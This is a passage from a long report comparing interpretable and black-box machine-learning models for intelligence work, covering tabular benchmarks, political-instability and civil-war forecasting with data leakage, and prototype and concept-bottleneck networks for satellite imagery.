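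The EBM also does better than the random forest, the black box that Breiman gave an A+ for prediction in 2001. The ratings imply that the EBM wins about 61 per cent of comparisons between the two. So Rudin was right about the black boxes that many organisations were using when she wrote, and probably about some they still use.

She would have a harder time with the newest ones. The published ranks imply that no version of the EBM came first on any of the 51 datasets, because the harmonic mean of each version's ranks is at least 42, and a single first place would have pulled it far below that. With 99 entries, the EBM could have missed first place by small margins, but someone who claims that interpretable models match the best black boxes would expect at least an occasional win.

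The entry in the table is also a little more accurate than the model an analyst would probably get. It averages the probabilities predicted by many EBMs, and the result is not exactly additive, so a single set of curves can't represent it exactly. An agency could average the curves instead, which would probably lose little accuracy. With default settings, the EBM's rating falls to 1192, though that entry also averages models, trained on eight overlapping parts of the data.

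The TabArena snapshot includes no scoring rules, rule lists or small optimal trees. A scoring rule is a special case of an additive model, so with plenty of data it will rarely beat a good EBM. But TabArena doesn't show how much more accuracy an agency would lose by moving from an EBM with twenty curves to a scoring rule with four items worth whole-number points.

### Why other studies find little trade-off

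Billa and colleagues' comparison of 16 interpretable methods, discussed earlier, used 216 datasets, four times as many as TabArena. They trained more than 700,000 models on these datasets, of which 137 were regression problems and 79 were classification problems. In regression they found a clear order, with EBMs and symbolic regression at the top. (Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, without assuming its shape in advance.) In classification they found no stable order. The best method varied by dataset, and measurable features of a dataset, such as its size or how uneven its classes were, didn't reliably predict which method would do best.

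All 16 methods were interpretable, so the study can't show how much accuracy any of them loses compared with a black box. It does show that an agency needs to try several interpretable classifiers, because if one performs poorly, that is little evidence about the others.

Billa and colleagues also summarise a study by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive models and found strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Kruschel and colleagues rated the EBM as one of the best modern additive models for combining the two. Billa and colleagues object that the study covered a narrow selection of datasets and left out other kinds of interpretable model.

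These results are compatible with TabArena's. An EBM can come close to boosted trees in AUC and still score below them 70 per cent of the time, so researchers can report either hardly any trade-off or a consistent one. The choice of comparison model also matters, since an EBM looks excellent beside a random forest, respectable beside CatBoost and clearly worse beside the foundation models of 2026.

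The accuracy gap also varies widely between datasets. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports results for several methods in macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases with false alarms and gives every class equal weight. On 1,000 credit records, logistic regression, a simple linear method, scored 0.701, while XGBoost, another boosted-tree black box, scored 0.716. On 581,012 records of forest cover, logistic regression scored 0.476 and XGBoost 0.942. Someone who saw only one of these results could conclude that the trade-off is negligible or that it is very large.

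Reading an interpretable model may help people see how to rework a dataset's columns, but TabArena does not test this possible advantage. Erickson and colleagues test every method without reworking the columns, and they acknowledge that reworking them could raise accuracy and change how the methods rank. Rudin's engineers made their biggest gains on New York's manholes by reworking columns after reading simple models. Teams with black boxes can also rework columns, so it is unclear which kind of model the omission hurts more.

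### How a tabular foundation model works

Boosted trees learn each table from scratch. A foundation model does most of its learning beforehand, usually on artificial data:

1. Software invents a random web of causes and effects, uses it to generate a table, and picks one variable as the outcome.
2. The network sees most of the rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the rest.
3. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, and the process repeats with new tables. Cheng and colleagues used 500,000 batches of 64 tables in the first of three stages.
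4. An agency then gives the finished network its own past cases together with a new one. The network returns a prediction without any further training.

The network has in effect been trained on millions of small prediction problems, which helps explain why these models do so well when data are scarce. An earlier section suggested that complex models were unlikely to outperform simple ones on a few thousand rows. That expectation is reasonable for a model trained from scratch but less safe for one pretrained on so many problems.

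### Showing the past cases behind a prediction

*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by the model's maker, Prior Labs, describes a last step that looks easy to follow. To classify a new case, the network gives each past case an attention weight and adds up the weights for each label. Suppose it gives one past smuggler a weight of 0.40, another 0.15, and divides the remaining 0.45 among harmless travellers. In outline, the new traveller's risk is then 0.55, the sum of the two smugglers' weights. Cheng and colleagues report that a 2026 study of how several foundation models work internally found that they all end in simple comparisons of this kind, despite their different designs.

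An analyst who saw the weights could open the two smugglers' files and judge whether the resemblance made sense. If one of the files belonged to a man the courts had cleared, she would have found a mistake that no list of important columns would show her.

But she couldn't find out why the network treated the cases as alike. A much older method, *k*-nearest neighbours, also predicts from similar past cases, but measures similarity with a formula anyone can write down. Its best TabArena rating is 993, against 1859 for TabPFN-3.5. The foundation model's advantage presumably comes largely from measuring similarity better, but its way of doing so is spread across 220 million parameters. By default, it also averages eight runs, each on a rearranged copy of the data, and the weights may fall on hundreds of past cases instead of two. By the definition used here, the model is still a black box, even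 though its last step is readable.

A network could instead produce a short linear formula for each new case. One traveller's score might be two points for paying cash plus one for a one-way ticket. The model would calculate the score from this formula, whereas LIME's formula approximates a black box from outside. An analyst could check the sum, but the network might give cash two points for this traveller and none for the next, and the reason for the difference would be hidden inside the network. With a scoring rule, an official can object to the two points once, for everybody, which isn't possible when 10,000 travellers each have their own formula.

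### Putting names to a network's features

Elhadri and colleagues built XNNTab from an ordinary neural network, trained separately on each dataset. They split the network's internal signals into a larger set of features, only some of which are active for any one case. Software then looked for a short rule, such as "aged 20 or under and works less than 25 hours a week", to describe the cases that activated each feature most strongly. The prediction is a weighted sum of the active features. The table gives macro F1 scores and the average number of active features an analyst would have to read about per decision.

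| Data | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 19 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 3 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 115 |

For spam, this trade-off is worthwhile. For credit, an analyst would read 19 rules to get the accuracy of a linear model, and for forest cover she would read 115 and still get much lower accuracy than with XGBoost.

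The rules also describe the features only roughly. On a set of personal records, one rule picks out girls aged 18 or under who work less than 25 hours a week, but it covers only 24 per cent of the cases that strongly activate its feature, so a reader would not know from the rule what the other 76 per cent have in common. The weighted sum is therefore faithful, but the names given to its features may not describe them accurately. Elhadri and colleagues call their model fully interpretable, yet they concede that the rules are post-hoc and that the software can't always find one.

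### Time, new groups and small tables

TabArena excludes most of what makes intelligence data hard. It leaves out datasets that should not be split at random, such as those where a model must predict later records from earlier ones, and datasets with fewer than 500 training cases. It also scores yes-or-no predictions by AUC, so a model could rank first and still be badly calibrated.

*Beyond IID* (2026) introduces a larger benchmark, BeyondArena, that fills some of these gaps. It has 142 datasets, with between 100 and a million training rows, and splits each one to match how people would use the predictions. An investigator looking for fraud in last year's transactions can test a model on a random sample of them. A bank that wants to stop next year's fraud has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones, because a random split would let the model train on transactions that came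 after the ones it is tested on. Other datasets hold back whole groups for testing, such as every patient from one hospital. A warning model meant for a country that isn't in its training data would need the same kind of test.

Foundation models were significantly better than everything else on half the datasets and at least matched the best alternative on another fifth. They did particularly well on tables with 1,000 training rows or fewer, and were weak on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on groups absent from the training rows. Time order by itself made no significant difference after the researchers controlled for table size. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that the newer model has caught up on unseen groups in tables of up to 100,000 rows, though this result comes from the model's maker.

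BeyondArena would be the better guide for an intelligence agency if it included an EBM, but its only simple models are linear. The ratings in Cheng and colleagues' snapshot imply that linear models lose to CatBoost in about 78 per cent of classification comparisons on BeyondArena and 87 per cent on TabArena. Simple models may therefore lose less accuracy on difficult data, but the two collections differ in many other ways, and the result for linear models may not apply to additive models such as EBMs.

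Neither benchmark reports separate results for very rare outcomes, and foundation models may be especially weak on them. The software that generates their training tables often discards tables in which the outcome is too hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may do worse on noisy data with weak signals, which most warning problems involve. They add that mislabelled past cases can make predictions worse without anyone noticing. An agency could mislabel many cases if it counts everyone it never investigated as harmless.

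### A test that could settle the question

An agency could run a competition to find out whether interpretable models lose accuracy on its own data. One team would try to build the best scoring rule, rule list or additive model, and the other the best black box. Both would get the same records up to a certain date, the same amount of time and the same access to experts who know the data. The interpretable team could correct the data after reading its models, as Rudin's team did, and the black-box team could look for faults with SHAP or LIME. No published comparison on intelligence data has given both teams these opportunities.

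Both models would then score new cases as they arrived, and each would flag the same number of people. Officers would check everyone flagged by either model, without knowing which model had flagged them. The agency would not need to find the threats that both models missed, since those don't affect the difference between the models. The choice of cases also wouldn't depend on whom the agency tended to suspect in the past, as it does when researchers test on past investigations.

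The main obstacle is the small number of threats. Suppose the black box would catch 8 per cent of threats that the interpretable model misses, and the interpretable model would catch 3 per cent that the black box misses. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that five-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the trial would need to include about 340 real threats. A customs service that looks for undeclared cash or drugs might see that many in a season. An agency that warns of coups would have to wait decades, and both models would be out of use by then.

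## Forecasting political instability with simple and complex models

Researchers compare warning models on past upheavals rather than waiting for new coups. The best-documented public example comes from the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA set up in 1994 at the request of a senior Clinton administration official. Its academics used open sources and published their data, so outsiders can check their work.

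### The Task Force model

In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to identify countries where instability would begin two years later. They defined instability as civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes", such as the collapse of a state's authority or a sharp turn from democracy towards dictatorship. They found 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years of data from 1955 to 2003, or one for every 53 country-years.

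Because onsets are rare, the team borrowed the case-control method, which medical researchers use to study uncommon diseases. It matched each onset with three randomly chosen countries from the same region that stayed stable, and compared all four using data from two years before the onset. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, its controls had been free of instability from at least 1965 to 1971, and all the data came from 1967. The matching prevents a model from scoring well just because some regions have more upheavals than others. After the team dropped onsets without reliable earlier data, 117 onsets and 351 controls remained.

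The model is a logistic regression, in effect a scoring rule with fractional weights, and it has only four inputs.

| Input | Comparison | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Type of regime | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 36.9 |
| | Partial autocracy, against full autocracy | 6.4 |
| | Partial democracy without factionalism, against full autocracy | 6.2 |
| | Full democracy, against full autocracy | 2.7 (not statistically significant) |
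| Infant mortality | 75th percentile, against 25th | 6.6 |
| Neighbours | Armed conflict in four or more bordering states, against fewer | 22.0 |
| Discrimination | State discriminates against a minority, against no such policy | 1.9 |

Factionalism means that rival blocs pursue narrow interests and refuse to compromise. If a full autocracy had a risk of 0.5 per cent, an otherwise similar partial democracy with factionalism would have a risk of about 16 per cent. The weights give only a rough estimate of this higher risk, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 13.5 to 101, so the risk could be between about 6 and 34 per cent.

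Because anyone can read the model, critics could challenge its most important input. They might not have known that this input mattered if it had been one of hundreds in a black box. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the people who label a country "factional" consider low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, so the model might partly use violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest and found no significant change in the weights for regime type.

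The team had expected to need many variables, complicated interactions and a separate model for each kind of instability. It also tried neural networks, which didn't predict substantially better. The choice of inputs mattered more, as it had for Rudin's team in New York. A ten-input model from earlier work by James Fearon and David Laitin, which included income, population and mountainous terrain, classified about 71 per cent of onsets and controls correctly. On the same data, the four-input model classified about 82 per cent correctly.

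### What "over 80 per cent" means

The Task Force's headline accuracy of over 80 per cent comes from the matched sample, in which one case in four was an onset. Goldstone and colleagues also tested how well an analyst using the model would have forecast instability from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they estimated the weights from earlier years only, ranked all eligible countries and treated the top fifth as warnings.

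| | Instability began | Country stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 | 995 |

The model warned of 86 per cent of the onsets, but only 18 of its 251 warnings, or 7 per cent, were correct. In ICD 203's terms, instability was "very unlikely" even in a country with a warning. The warnings were still useful, because instability was about four times as likely in a country with a warning as in the average country, and only 0.3 per cent of the cases without a warning ended in instability. An agency could use the model to choose 25 countries a year for closer study. Accuracy is as misleading here as in the border example, because a model that never gave a warning would have been 98 per cent accurate, compared with 81 per cent for this one.

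An official could easily misread results from the matched sample, where 87 per cent of cases in the riskiest tenth were onsets. In the worldwide test, the riskiest tenth contained 14 onsets among about 125 country-years, or roughly 11 per cent. Some of the other warnings may have been early rather than wrong, since Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the riskiest tenth become unstable within five years.

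The worldwide test was also less strict than it looks. The weights came only from earlier years, but the team had chosen the four inputs after studying records up to 2003, which include most of the onsets in the test. Three of the four onsets that the team added to its records later fell in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Even without this overlap, the 95 per cent confidence interval for detecting 18 of 21 onsets would run from about 64 to 97 per cent.

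Officials also still have most of their work to do after a warning. *Estimating State Instability* (2012), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, observes that quantitative models have helped to warn of crises but not to plan responses to them.

### Leaked outcomes in civil-war forecasts

The Task Force found no advantage in neural networks, but other researchers soon reported a large one for random forests. In *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset Data*, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016) tested a random forest against three logistic regressions that political scientists had built to explain civil wars. The forest had an AUC of 0.94 on data it had supposedly never used, while the older models scored between 0.69 and 0.90.

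Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, traced this advantage to data leakage, in which a model benefits, in training or testing, from information it would not have in real use. For example, a model that predicts high blood pressure may look excellent if its inputs include whether the patient already takes drugs for it. Leakage also occurs when the same person appears in both the training and the test data, or when a model learns from events that happened after those it has to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields.

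In the civil-war case, the leak came from software that filled in missing values. Suppose past records show that agricultural exports average 8 per cent of the economy in countries that stay at peace and 15 per cent in countries where war breaks out. The test file has no export figures, but it records which countries went to war, which a real forecaster would not know. If the software can use that column, it may fill in about 15 for the countries with wars and about 8 for the rest. A model that predicts war whenever exports exceed 11 per cent will then be right every time, although nobody knows what any of these countries exported.

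More than 95 per cent of the values in Muchlinski and colleagues' test file were missing, and 70 of its 90 columns were empty. The software had filled in export figures within a narrow range for peaceful countries and a much wider range for countries with wars. A random forest can learn that a figure inside the narrow range means peace, but a logistic regression can't, because it assumes that risk either rises or falls steadily as exports grow. The filled-in figures therefore leaked the outcome in a way that helped the forest more than the regression.

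Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with invented data. They gave each of 2,000 cases a single input that was slightly higher, on average, before a war, so that even the best possible forecaster would be right about 69 per cent of the time. They then deleted some values and filled the gaps with the same software. The more data they deleted, the more accurate the random forest appeared to be.

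An earlier version of their paper, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gives each model's AUC before and after they removed the leak.

| Model | Originally reported | Rerun with the leak | Leak removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon and Laitin (logistic) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Collier and Hoeffler (logistic) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Hegre and Sambanis (logistic) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
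| Muchlinski and colleagues (random forest) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

The last column is a poor guide to how well any of these models can forecast, because the file has too few real values to test them well. Two other papers that reused the filled-in data provide better evidence. In the first, by Colaresi and Mahmood, about a fifth of the test values were missing. Correcting the leak lowered the AUC of their random forest from 0.91 to 0.75, while that of Fearon and Laitin's model rose from 0.77 to 0.79. In the second, by Wang, the correction reduced the complex models' advantage from 0.14 to 0.01. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on years before 1988 and tested them on later years, the logistic regressions scored between 0.77 and 0.80 and the complex models between 0.73 and 0.77.

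Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers and found errors in four, the same four that claimed complex models were superior. A black box might still forecast civil wars better, but these errors remove most of the evidence that one had done so. The logistic regressions also matched the random forests, though they weren't designed for forecasting.

The episode weakens the case for trusting a black box because of its test record. The leak went unnoticed through two published critiques and a revision of Muchlinski and colleagues' code, and nobody could have found it by reading the paper. An additive model might have exposed it, because the curve for agricultural exports would probably have shown a strange dip in risk over one narrow range. But interpretability did not guarantee detection, since the leak had also inflated the scores of the logistic regressions, whose weights anyone could read.

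### A theory-based model and 11 wars

In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) used theories of how conflicts escalate to choose a small set of inputs for a simple model. The inputs came from records of events, such as how governments and their opponents had recently treated each other. Blair and Sambanis reported that this model forecast civil wars better than models built by software that searched the data without a theory, or models based on slow-changing features of a country.

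Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) re-examined Blair and Sambanis's work in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* and reported several important mistakes. Blair and Sambanis replied in the same journal.

The test data contained only 11 onsets, too few to settle the argument. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the theory-based model's AUC of 0.85 had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, a range that runs from mediocre to excellent ranking. Its lead over each of the four alternatives they tested was small enough to be due to chance. Theory can still help an analyst choose inputs when there are too few wars to learn from, but this comparison doesn't show that theory improved the forecasts.

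### The "no change" baseline

Countries at war this year will probably be at war next year, so a model can achieve high accuracy by predicting no change. The fourth paper in which Kapoor and Narayanan found errors, by Kaufman and colleagues, reported accuracy of about 99 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for always predicting peace. But the model predicted whether a war would be under way, which is much easier than predicting whether one would begin, and some columns in its data effectively recorded the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan removed those columns and added a tougher baseline that repeated the previous year's outcome.

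| Method | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|
| Always predict peace | 86.1% |
| Repeat last year's outcome | 97.5% |
| Lasso (a simple linear method) | 97.5% |
| Logistic regression | 97.2% |
| Random forest | 95.9% |

None of the models beat the forecast of no change, which is useless as a warning because it never predicts a new war.

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run ViEWS, a public system that forecasts deaths from fighting month by month, up to three years ahead. It covers whole countries and, in some regions, squares of land about 55 kilometres across. Its organisers have held competitions for outside teams. In the one that began in 2020, teams forecast changes in the number of deaths, so a forecast of no change was the natural baseline.

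A forecast of no change can be hard to beat, even for a model that gives useful warnings. Suppose deaths rise by ten in three of 100 districts and stay the same in the other 97. A model correctly predicts all three rises but also predicts a rise of ten in four of the others. Its average error is 0.4 deaths per district, compared with 0.3 for a forecast of no change. The model scores worse, but an analyst who wants to know where violence may break out would much rather have it. Competitions therefore need a measure that rewards finding new violence, as well as one for overall error.

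### Where more detail has helped

Detailed data seem to help most in predicting where existing violence will continue. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* used two decades of local records from Colombia and Indonesia, with hundreds of risk factors, to predict violence a year ahead. The models reliably found persistent hot spots and did best with detailed histories of each type of violence. They predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly, even though the two countries had the richest local data available. The study concludes that such models fall short of a workable early-warning system.

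A model can use more detailed inputs without being a black box. An aid agency that wants to know which districts to avoid could put last year's count of each type of attack into an additive model, whose curves would show how the predicted risk changes with each count.

Forecasts of deaths need to express much more uncertainty than yes-or-no warnings. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) examined how fighting intensified and subsided within wars from 1946 to 2008. Civil wars tended to subside once they became very large, while wars between states remained at risk of further escalation. Small differences early in a war can therefore lead to very different death tolls, and a single predicted number would hide this. A later ViEWS competition, in 2023 and 2024, asked teams to give probabilities for a range of possible death tolls.

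Text can supply information that annual statistics provide too late. Economists turned 3.8 million newspaper articles into inputs for a worldwide model. They report that the model forecasts at least as well as models based on standard data and can use news as it appears. Analysts need some machine learning to turn so many articles into inputs, but they could still use an interpretable model for the final forecast.

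Large language models can process news reports directly, but testing them on past crises risks a new kind of leakage. A model trained on text from 2025 may appear to forecast a 2021 coup because its training data included reports of that coup. Removing the date from the question won't help if the names of the president and the generals identify the event. The safest test is to record the model's forecasts now and compare them with what happens, but this again requires a long wait for enough coups to occur.

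## Interpretable networks for satellite and aerial imagery

Forecasters of civil war can use variables such as infant mortality, which mean the same thing for every country, but a pixel's position in a satellite image has no fixed meaning. The pixel in row 200, column 300 may show a launcher in one image and bare sand in the next. If the camera's aim shifts by a few metres, most of the pixel values change although the scene is the same. A scoring rule that gave two points for a dark pixel in that position would therefore be useless, even though an analyst could read it easily.

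An interpretable model for images therefore needs inputs with a stable meaning, such as "radar dish" or "looks like this launcher". The two main interpretable designs both use a large neural network to produce these inputs from the pixels, and simplify only the last step, from parts or concepts to a decision. A person can follow that step, but following it helps an analyst only if a score labelled "radar" measures whether a radar is present.

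### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored example parts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet, with Rudin as a co-author and some funding from a US military research laboratory. It classifies an image in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network converts the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a feature vector, a list of at least 128 numbers that summarises what is in that part of the picture.
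2. ProtoPNet measures the distance *d* between each cell's vector and each stored prototype, which is a vector of the same length, and converts the distance into a similarity.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights, adds them up for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

The similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

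where ε is a small constant that stops the result from becoming infinite. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores only 0.7.

During training, the software pulls patches of each image towards prototypes of the correct class and pushes them away from those of other classes. It then replaces every prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that an analyst can see what the prototype stands for. If the network labels a vehicle a missile launcher, she can look up the training photographs of launchers that it matched and see how much each match added to the score. Finally, the software adjusts the weights and shrinks the negative ones, so that the network rarely chooses a class just because the image doesn't resemble another class.

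On the photographs of 200 bird species that Chen and colleagues used, adding prototypes changed the accuracy of six standard networks by between −3.5 and +2.9 percentage points. Other researchers have since used ProtoPNet to search pictures from a Mars rover (*Interactive Mars Image Content-Based Search with Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2024).

### Matches that people can't see

Two patches can have similar vectors without looking alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). They started with bird photographs in which ProtoPNet had correctly matched the bird's head to a stored head, then changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. ProtoPNet still classified the species correctly, but it now matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with even higher similarity.

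Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment is more worrying for an agency because the failure doesn't require an opponent to edit the pixels of a satellite image, which an opponent usually can't do. They heavily compressed the training photographs of half the species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. When they tested the network on uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarities fell sharply, although a person could hardly tell the two versions apart. The network had partly learned to recognise traces of compression, and the displayed prototypes didn't show this.

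An agency could easily create the same problem. If most of its pictures of air-defence sites came from one satellite and most of its pictures of farms from another, a prototype labelled "launcher" might partly match the first satellite's image processing. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. They suspect that speckle, which also appears in radar satellite images, would cause similar trouble in ultrasound scans.

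ProtoPNet can also highlight the wrong place. It enlarges its grid of 49 cells into a heat map and draws a box around the strongest 5 per cent. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a block 32 pixels wide, but its vector can depend on pixels well outside that block. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) tested ProtoPNet and a related model on birds and cars, and found that the boxes did not identify the regions that mattered. Such boxes can also make a sound network look biased. An analyst who saw a box around the road beside a launcher might wrongly conclude that the network was recognising roads. The box is in effect a saliency map and needs the same checks.

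Researchers have proposed partial repairs. The 2023 study recommends more faithful ways of drawing the boxes. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) adds a training term that rewards alignment between the heat map and the image, and also hides parts of the training images. Together, these changes made the heat maps more stable when the researchers modified a picture. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different fault, that many prototypes of a class show nearly the same thing. It groups features from a large pretrained vision network so that each prototype covers a distinct part. This would give an analyst more varied examples but wouldn't by itself prevent a match on compression traces.

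Background is harder to deal with in overhead images than in bird photographs. A review, *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024), notes that prototypes resembling several classes tend to show background, and Chen and colleagues remove such prototypes automatically. A forest is weak evidence of a bird's identity if the bird can fly elsewhere, but a ring of tracks in the desert may be good evidence of a missile site.

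### Concept-bottleneck networks

A concept-bottleneck network first predicts concepts that people have named and then decides from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways to train the two halves:

- **Independent training.** Each half learns separately from people's labels. The decision half learns from the correct concepts, such as "radar: yes".
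- **Sequential training.** The concept half learns first. The decision half then learns from its scores, including its mistakes.
- **Joint training.** Both halves learn at once, and the software minimises the decision error plus λ times the concept error.

A small λ lets the software distort the concept scores if that improves the decision. In Koh and colleagues' test on bird photographs, the error rate was 20 per cent with joint training, 24 per cent with independent training and 17.5 per cent with an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, all three versions did at least as well as the ordinary network.

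The main attraction is that an analyst can correct a concept. Suppose a network detects air-defence sites using three concepts. Revetments are earth banks that protect launchers from blast, and launchers often stand in a ring around a radar. The network multiplies each concept score by a fixed number of points, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability with the same formula and offset of −4 as the earlier vetting form.

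| Concept | Points | Network's score | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revetments | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Radar | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Launchers in a ring | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Probability of an air-defence site | | | 69% | 27% |

The analyst recognises the "radar" as a water tower from its long shadow. She sets the radar score to zero, and the probability falls from "likely" to "unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale. She might then notice that the earth banks surround fuel tanks and correct that concept too. With an ordinary network, she could only have accepted or rejected the 69 per cent as a whole.

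Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in a four-grade severity score from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained networks improved most when all the concepts were corrected, because their decision half had learned from correct concepts. But one jointly trained network with a very small λ became slightly worse after corrections. Real analysts will benefit less than the simulation suggests, because they sometimes make mistakes, such as identifying a radar as a water tower.

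### Concept scores with hidden information

The jointly trained network got worse because its concept scores carried information about the answer beyond the concepts they were named after, a problem researchers call concept leakage. If the "radar" score also rises when a site has wide looping roads, an analyst who sets it to zero also removes the evidence of the roads.

Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, detected leakage by training networks that used only one concept at a time and comparing each with a decision rule that received the concept's true value. Jointly trained networks predicted better than the rule, so their scores must have contained information beyond the concept itself. Networks trained independently or sequentially did about as well as the rule.

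Training in stages does not fully prevent the decision half of a network from using information other than the concepts themselves. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the correct answer to both questions was always no, and the decision half should have done no better than chance, or 50 per cent. After sequential training it was right 69 per cent of the time. The concept scores varied slightly with the shape of each digit, and the decision half learned to use that variation.

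In another of their experiments, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the network had scores for only two. A model given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained concept network reached 0.999 because its two scores also carried information about the third concept. Neither adding a spare, unnamed score nor forcing the scores to be uncorrelated reliably kept this extra information out of the named scores.

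An obvious fix is to round each score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data with concepts that contained no information about the answer, and accuracy correctly fell to about 50 per cent. Rounding also discards real uncertainty, such as whether a blurred shape is a radar. The researchers recovered some of it by running the network many times with random parts switched off and rounding each result separately. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about simple images. Twenty such concepts can be combined in more than a million ways, so a short list is safer.

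*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes another repair, which adds a direct path from the image to the decision so that the concept scores don't have to carry the extra information. However, analysts can't follow what passes along the direct path. Koh and colleagues add that correcting a single concept would no longer have a clean effect, because the direct path may carry information about the same concept.

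Leakage also has defenders, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicates. If the list of concepts omits something important, a network that leaks can be much more accurate, as the 0.999 shows. Leakage may be acceptable when choosing which images to open first. But an analyst who relied on such a network to justify a judgement would give officials a list of reasons that leaves out part of the evidence.

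### Concepts from vision-language models

Koh and colleagues' networks need people to label every concept in the training images. Labelling 20 concepts in each of 10,000 images would take an agency about 560 hours at ten seconds per label. On the X-rays, though, a sequentially trained network needed only about a quarter of the data to match an ordinary one. Some of the concept labels supplied with the bird photographs were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the label that most birds of that species had. The same clean-up would be dangerous for air-defence sites, because it would mark a radar as present even where the crew had driven it away.

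Recent systems avoid most of this labelling by using vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures. One such model, CLIP, converts an image and a phrase into vectors, and the similarity between the vectors serves as the concept score. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) feeds CLIP's scores into an additive model with one curve per concept. Most of the curves are flat except around a threshold, where they rise or fall steeply.

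With about five concepts per class, the additive version was 86 per cent accurate on EuroSAT, which has ten types of land cover, against 83 per cent for a weighted sum of concepts. On RESISC45, which has 45 types of scene, the figures were 84.5 and 83.5 per cent. Both are concept models, so these comparisons don't show how much accuracy either one loses against an ordinary network.

The additive version was much less prone to one kind of leakage, in which an irrelevant concept contains information about a relevant one. In the weighted sum for EuroSAT, streetlights and road signs counted as evidence for "sea or lake". Bénard and colleagues, who work mostly at the defence company Thales, then added fake concepts made from noise and the scores of real ones. Half of the concepts that the weighted sum selected for EuroSAT were fake, compared with none for the additive version. An explainable boosting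 machine did almost as well on EuroSAT, but on RESISC45 most of the concepts it selected were fake, and it classified only 17 per cent of the images correctly. The additive version can still leak information that is not in any listed concept.

Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, did no training. They collected 800 satellite images of six types of industrial site, including refineries and nuclear plants, in the United States, India and China. Their system asks a general-purpose language model that accepts images whether a particular feature, such as a thin flare stack, is visible. The probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" is the concept score, and the average of a site type's concept scores is the score for that type.

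Prompting the model, Gemma 4, to rate its own confidence worked less well. Its rating was at least 90 per cent in 98.7 per cent of 35,200 answers, and averaged 93 per cent for both "present" and "absent" answers.

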